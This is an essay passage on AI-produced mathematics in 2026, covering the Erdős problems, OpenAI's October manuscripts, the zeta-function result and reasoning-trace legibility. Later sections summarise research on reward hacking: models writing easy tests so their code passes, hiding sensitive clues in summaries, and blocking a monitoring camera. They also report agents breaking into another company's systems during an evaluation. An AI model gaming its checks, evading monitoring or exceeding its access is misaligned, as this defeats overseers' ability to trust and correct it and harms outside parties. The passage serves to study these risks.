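The proof counts the same thing in two ways, a technique students learn, and every step is familiar. Yet people had proved only special cases in more than 60 years. Because it is a proof rather than a counterexample, nobody can attribute it to a lucky construction. If the difficulty lay in choosing what to count, Gowers's hint might be short but very hard to guess.

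Problem 74 suggests otherwise. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be almost two-colorable in every finite part and still need infinitely many colors. Astra showed that three colors are enough when the parts are close enough to two-colorable. It found a disproof in every attempt, and the six disproofs appear to use three different arguments. Since the problem has several short solutions, one of which cost $47, it may have stayed open mainly because people expected the opposite answer.

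Adamczewski and Bloom are careful about calling these proofs novel. They say that a small change in existing methods can solve a famous problem, and that experts have not yet digested the proofs. Bloom thinks the solution to problem 571 seems the most difficult of the five, but mathematicians still have to work out how it relates to earlier research.

### The October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Independent mathematicians had not yet verified many of them, International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result worth publishing for roughly one in eleven. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of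 the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, on the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Self-verification should have caught this kind of error.

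The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000, far too little for thousands of agents working together. They also count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things. If the October proofs hold up, there is no longer much reason for that relief.

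The most prominent result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians know that the important zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Earlier work excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges. The new manuscript excludes them above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, together a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues report that the result has a Lean proof with a nine-line statement, and that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check.

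The result is unusual, though the method behind it is less so. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. But the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average does not apply to it.

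The September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from a different method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Mint reports that it took about 88 hours, which would add up to about 100 years of continuous work if every agent ran throughout.

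People were also close behind, or perhaps ahead. The proof followed a method similar to one that two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had used. OpenAI denied to Scientific American that their work had influenced the proof, but even if it did not, the case is poor evidence that people would not have found the route.

### Whether the steps in the trace look ordinary

A finished proof can consist of ordinary steps even if the reasoning trace that produced it does not. Reinforcement learning on final answers does not directly reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. When Guo and colleagues tried to fix R1-Zero's language mixing by rewarding its successor for staying in one language, the successor's performance dropped slightly.

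*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, before returning to a clear final answer. This happened more on harder questions. Accuracy fell by about half when the models had to answer from the readable parts alone, which suggests that the unreadable text helped. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable traces were not more accurate. Some of the unreadable text may therefore be a side effect of training rather than a better way to reason.

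*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes passages from OpenAI's o3 in which words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" recur with meanings that are hard to work out.

For the mathematical results of 2026, outsiders mostly see edited text. In May, OpenAI released an abridged chain of thought. The lines that Alon and colleagues quote from it are in plain English, including "Number fields deserve a closer look." In August, OpenAI published ten more results with what its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the model's narration of its thinking. Willison (2026) describes the narration as the model's reconstruction of how each proof came together, based on unpublished reasoning. The October release has summaries for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to calling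 them "reasoning traces."

There is good evidence from the proofs that the steps are ordinary, but only weak evidence from the traces. Gowers saw no sign in the chain of thought that the model explores possible hints less efficiently than people do, though he acknowledged that the model might do much more thinking than it writes down at each step.

### Plans that no single step reveals

In mathematics, a surprising combination of acceptable steps is welcome, because a checker can test the result. When a model acts in the world, the same combination can amount to a strategy that its overseers neither wanted nor foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues studied this in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning increases the total reward over a whole sequence of actions,

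r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

so it strengthens an early action for what that action makes possible later, even if an overseer cannot see the connection.

In one task, a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Suppose its programs pass demanding tests 60% of the time and easy ones 95% of the time. Training then favors easy tests. An overseer who checks only the tests or only the program may miss this, because the tests may seem just a little brief and the program does pass them.

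In another task, a model must summarize loan applications without the applicants' sensitive details and then make decisions from its summaries. The reward reflects biased past decisions, so the model earns more by hiding a clue to the sensitive detail in its summary. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. It learns to block the camera with a box so that it can push in more boxes and collect more reward.

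Farquhar and colleagues' remedy rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer judges it. An early action then gets no credit for a later reward that the overseer did not expect. However, this also discourages good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. A model trained this way would be rewarded less for pursuing an approach like Tsimerman's growing number systems if its overseer found it unpromising.

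A person who looked for these strategies would find them quickly. The overseers could have understood them but had not considered them, so a plan can go unnoticed even when every step in it is ordinary.

The same issue arose outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' reasoning and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Wanting to know how one will be graded is an ordinary aim, but nobody running the evaluation intended the outcome. However, hundreds of agents took part and exchanged messages, so the incident is better evidence of what many agents do together than of what a model can invent in a single trace.

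### Persistence and scale, or novelty

These results can also be explained without anything new in how the models reason. On this reading, the models can draw on more of the literature than any person, do not get bored, and can spend time on statements that are probably false. Bloom says that models often get their most surprising results by continuing where people would have stopped. Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, who choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, with models that go through entire lists of problems and solve some.

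Several cases fit this reading. OpenAI presented its August results as solutions to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and one of them settled an old question in the theory of infinite groups. But the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that two earlier papers show people had not reached a stalemate on that question. The model added a further step to work that people were already doing. Scientific American also reported that most of AI's early help with Erdős problems was a form of literature search.

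Scale explains less of a model's success when every attempt succeeds. Astra proved the result about primes in all four attempts, for $154 to $249 each, and Adamczewski and Bloom believe that its proofs contain three distinct arguments. Each attempt took at least eight hours, so persistence within an attempt mattered, but Astra did not need thousands of attempts to get one success.

Persistence is really part of learned search, which works by trying and discarding many ordinary proposals. If the models succeeded only through persistence, that supports the claim that people would not have found some of these solutions with the effort they were prepared to spend, but not the claim that the models formed new concepts. Forming new concepts would be closer to what Boden meant by changing the rules of a conceptual space. Bloom notes that the unit distance disproof introduced no powerful new geometric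 tools.

A proof that needed a long sequence of unexpected hints would be better evidence of novelty. Gowers said in May that he expected models to solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The zeta function result is a strong candidate, but OpenAI said it came from a different procedure, so it is unclear how much of it one model found in one line of reasoning.
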